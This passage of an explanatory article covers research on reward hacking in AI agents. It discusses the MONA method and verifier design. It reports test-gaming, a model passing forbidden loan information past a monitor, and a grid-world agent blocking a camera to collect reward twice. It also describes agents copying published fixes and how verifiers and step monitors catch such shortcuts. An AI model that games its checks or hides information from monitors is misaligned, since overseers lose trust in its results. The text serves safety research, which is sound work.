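This experiment is direct evidence that optimising later rewards can cause test-gaming, though in an artificial setting. Gemini could already solve most such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer at the start to leave room for improvement. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how common test-gaming is.

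In another experiment, on simulated loan decisions, ordinary training led a model to pass along information it was supposed to leave out, in a form a monitor missed. MONA prevented this when the approval came from a prediction, but not when it came from running a frozen model to see what decision followed.

### What MONA costs

The downside of MONA is clearest in a small grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent receives 1 for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, but an agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera with one box so that it can push in both and collect the reward twice.

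An agent that considers only its next reward has no reason even to walk towards a box, so the approval has to guide it. With accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. Adding noise to the approval meant the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, there was a planning distance long enough for pushing in one box but too short for the camera trick.

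MONA therefore turns a sparse reward into a dense one, and it needs an overseer who knows which steps are promising. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the expected return from letting an expert take over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But an overseer who underestimates a brilliant move will discourage it. Their example is a move that top players first took for a mistake when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played it against Lee Sedol in their 2016 match.

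The MONA paper does not recommend the method for current systems, and it does not measure how much the method would reduce performance in realistic work. MONA also does not prevent an agent from writing the triangle lookup function, because that takes only a single step. The paper argues that one-step tricks are usually easier to detect, provided the designer makes each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

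### Whether better verifiers are enough

Better verifiers would have prevented many of these failures without a denser reward. In the MONA experiment, checking whether the tests covered the problem would have reduced the reward for easy tests. Similarly, when the Qwen team trained a model to build web pages using a judge that looked only at code and fixed screenshots, the model wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. When the judge instead clicked through the page in a browser, code length stayed stable and the pages scored higher in testing.

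*Multi-step SWE* uses careful verifiers that rebuild the program from the agent's source code, run it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs, and give a score of zero if fewer tests run than should. Some of the tests are public, so an agent could memorise the answers. For those tasks, the verifiers also run altered versions of the tests with different correct outputs, which would catch a program that only looks up memorised answers. The designers attacked their own verifiers during development to find remaining weaknesses.

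A stricter verifier can also reject correct work. The Qwen team found that some tasks built from GitHub had tests that checked something unrelated to the instructions or required a spelling mistake in the output. Such faulty tasks were much more common among those a model never solved than among those it often solved. Some tasks that look like hard exploration problems therefore have broken verifiers, and more attempts at them would only waste computation. Removing faulty tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same.

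Tests of the finished program cannot catch an agent that copied the published fix, because the copied fix works. The developer wanted the agent to learn debugging, and can tell that it didn't only by checking the record of its steps. The Qwen team's monitor checks these steps, which makes it a form of process supervision. It penalises only certain steps and leaves the agent free to choose the rest, so nobody has to define progress.

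After each stretch of training, a language model reviews a sample of attempts, including ones that passed, and the team adds any new recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list. The team argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents improve. Farquhar and colleagues agree that detecting and patching reward hacks is the right approach for now. But patching works only if someone can recognise the hack, and they expect that to fail for sufficiently capable agents.
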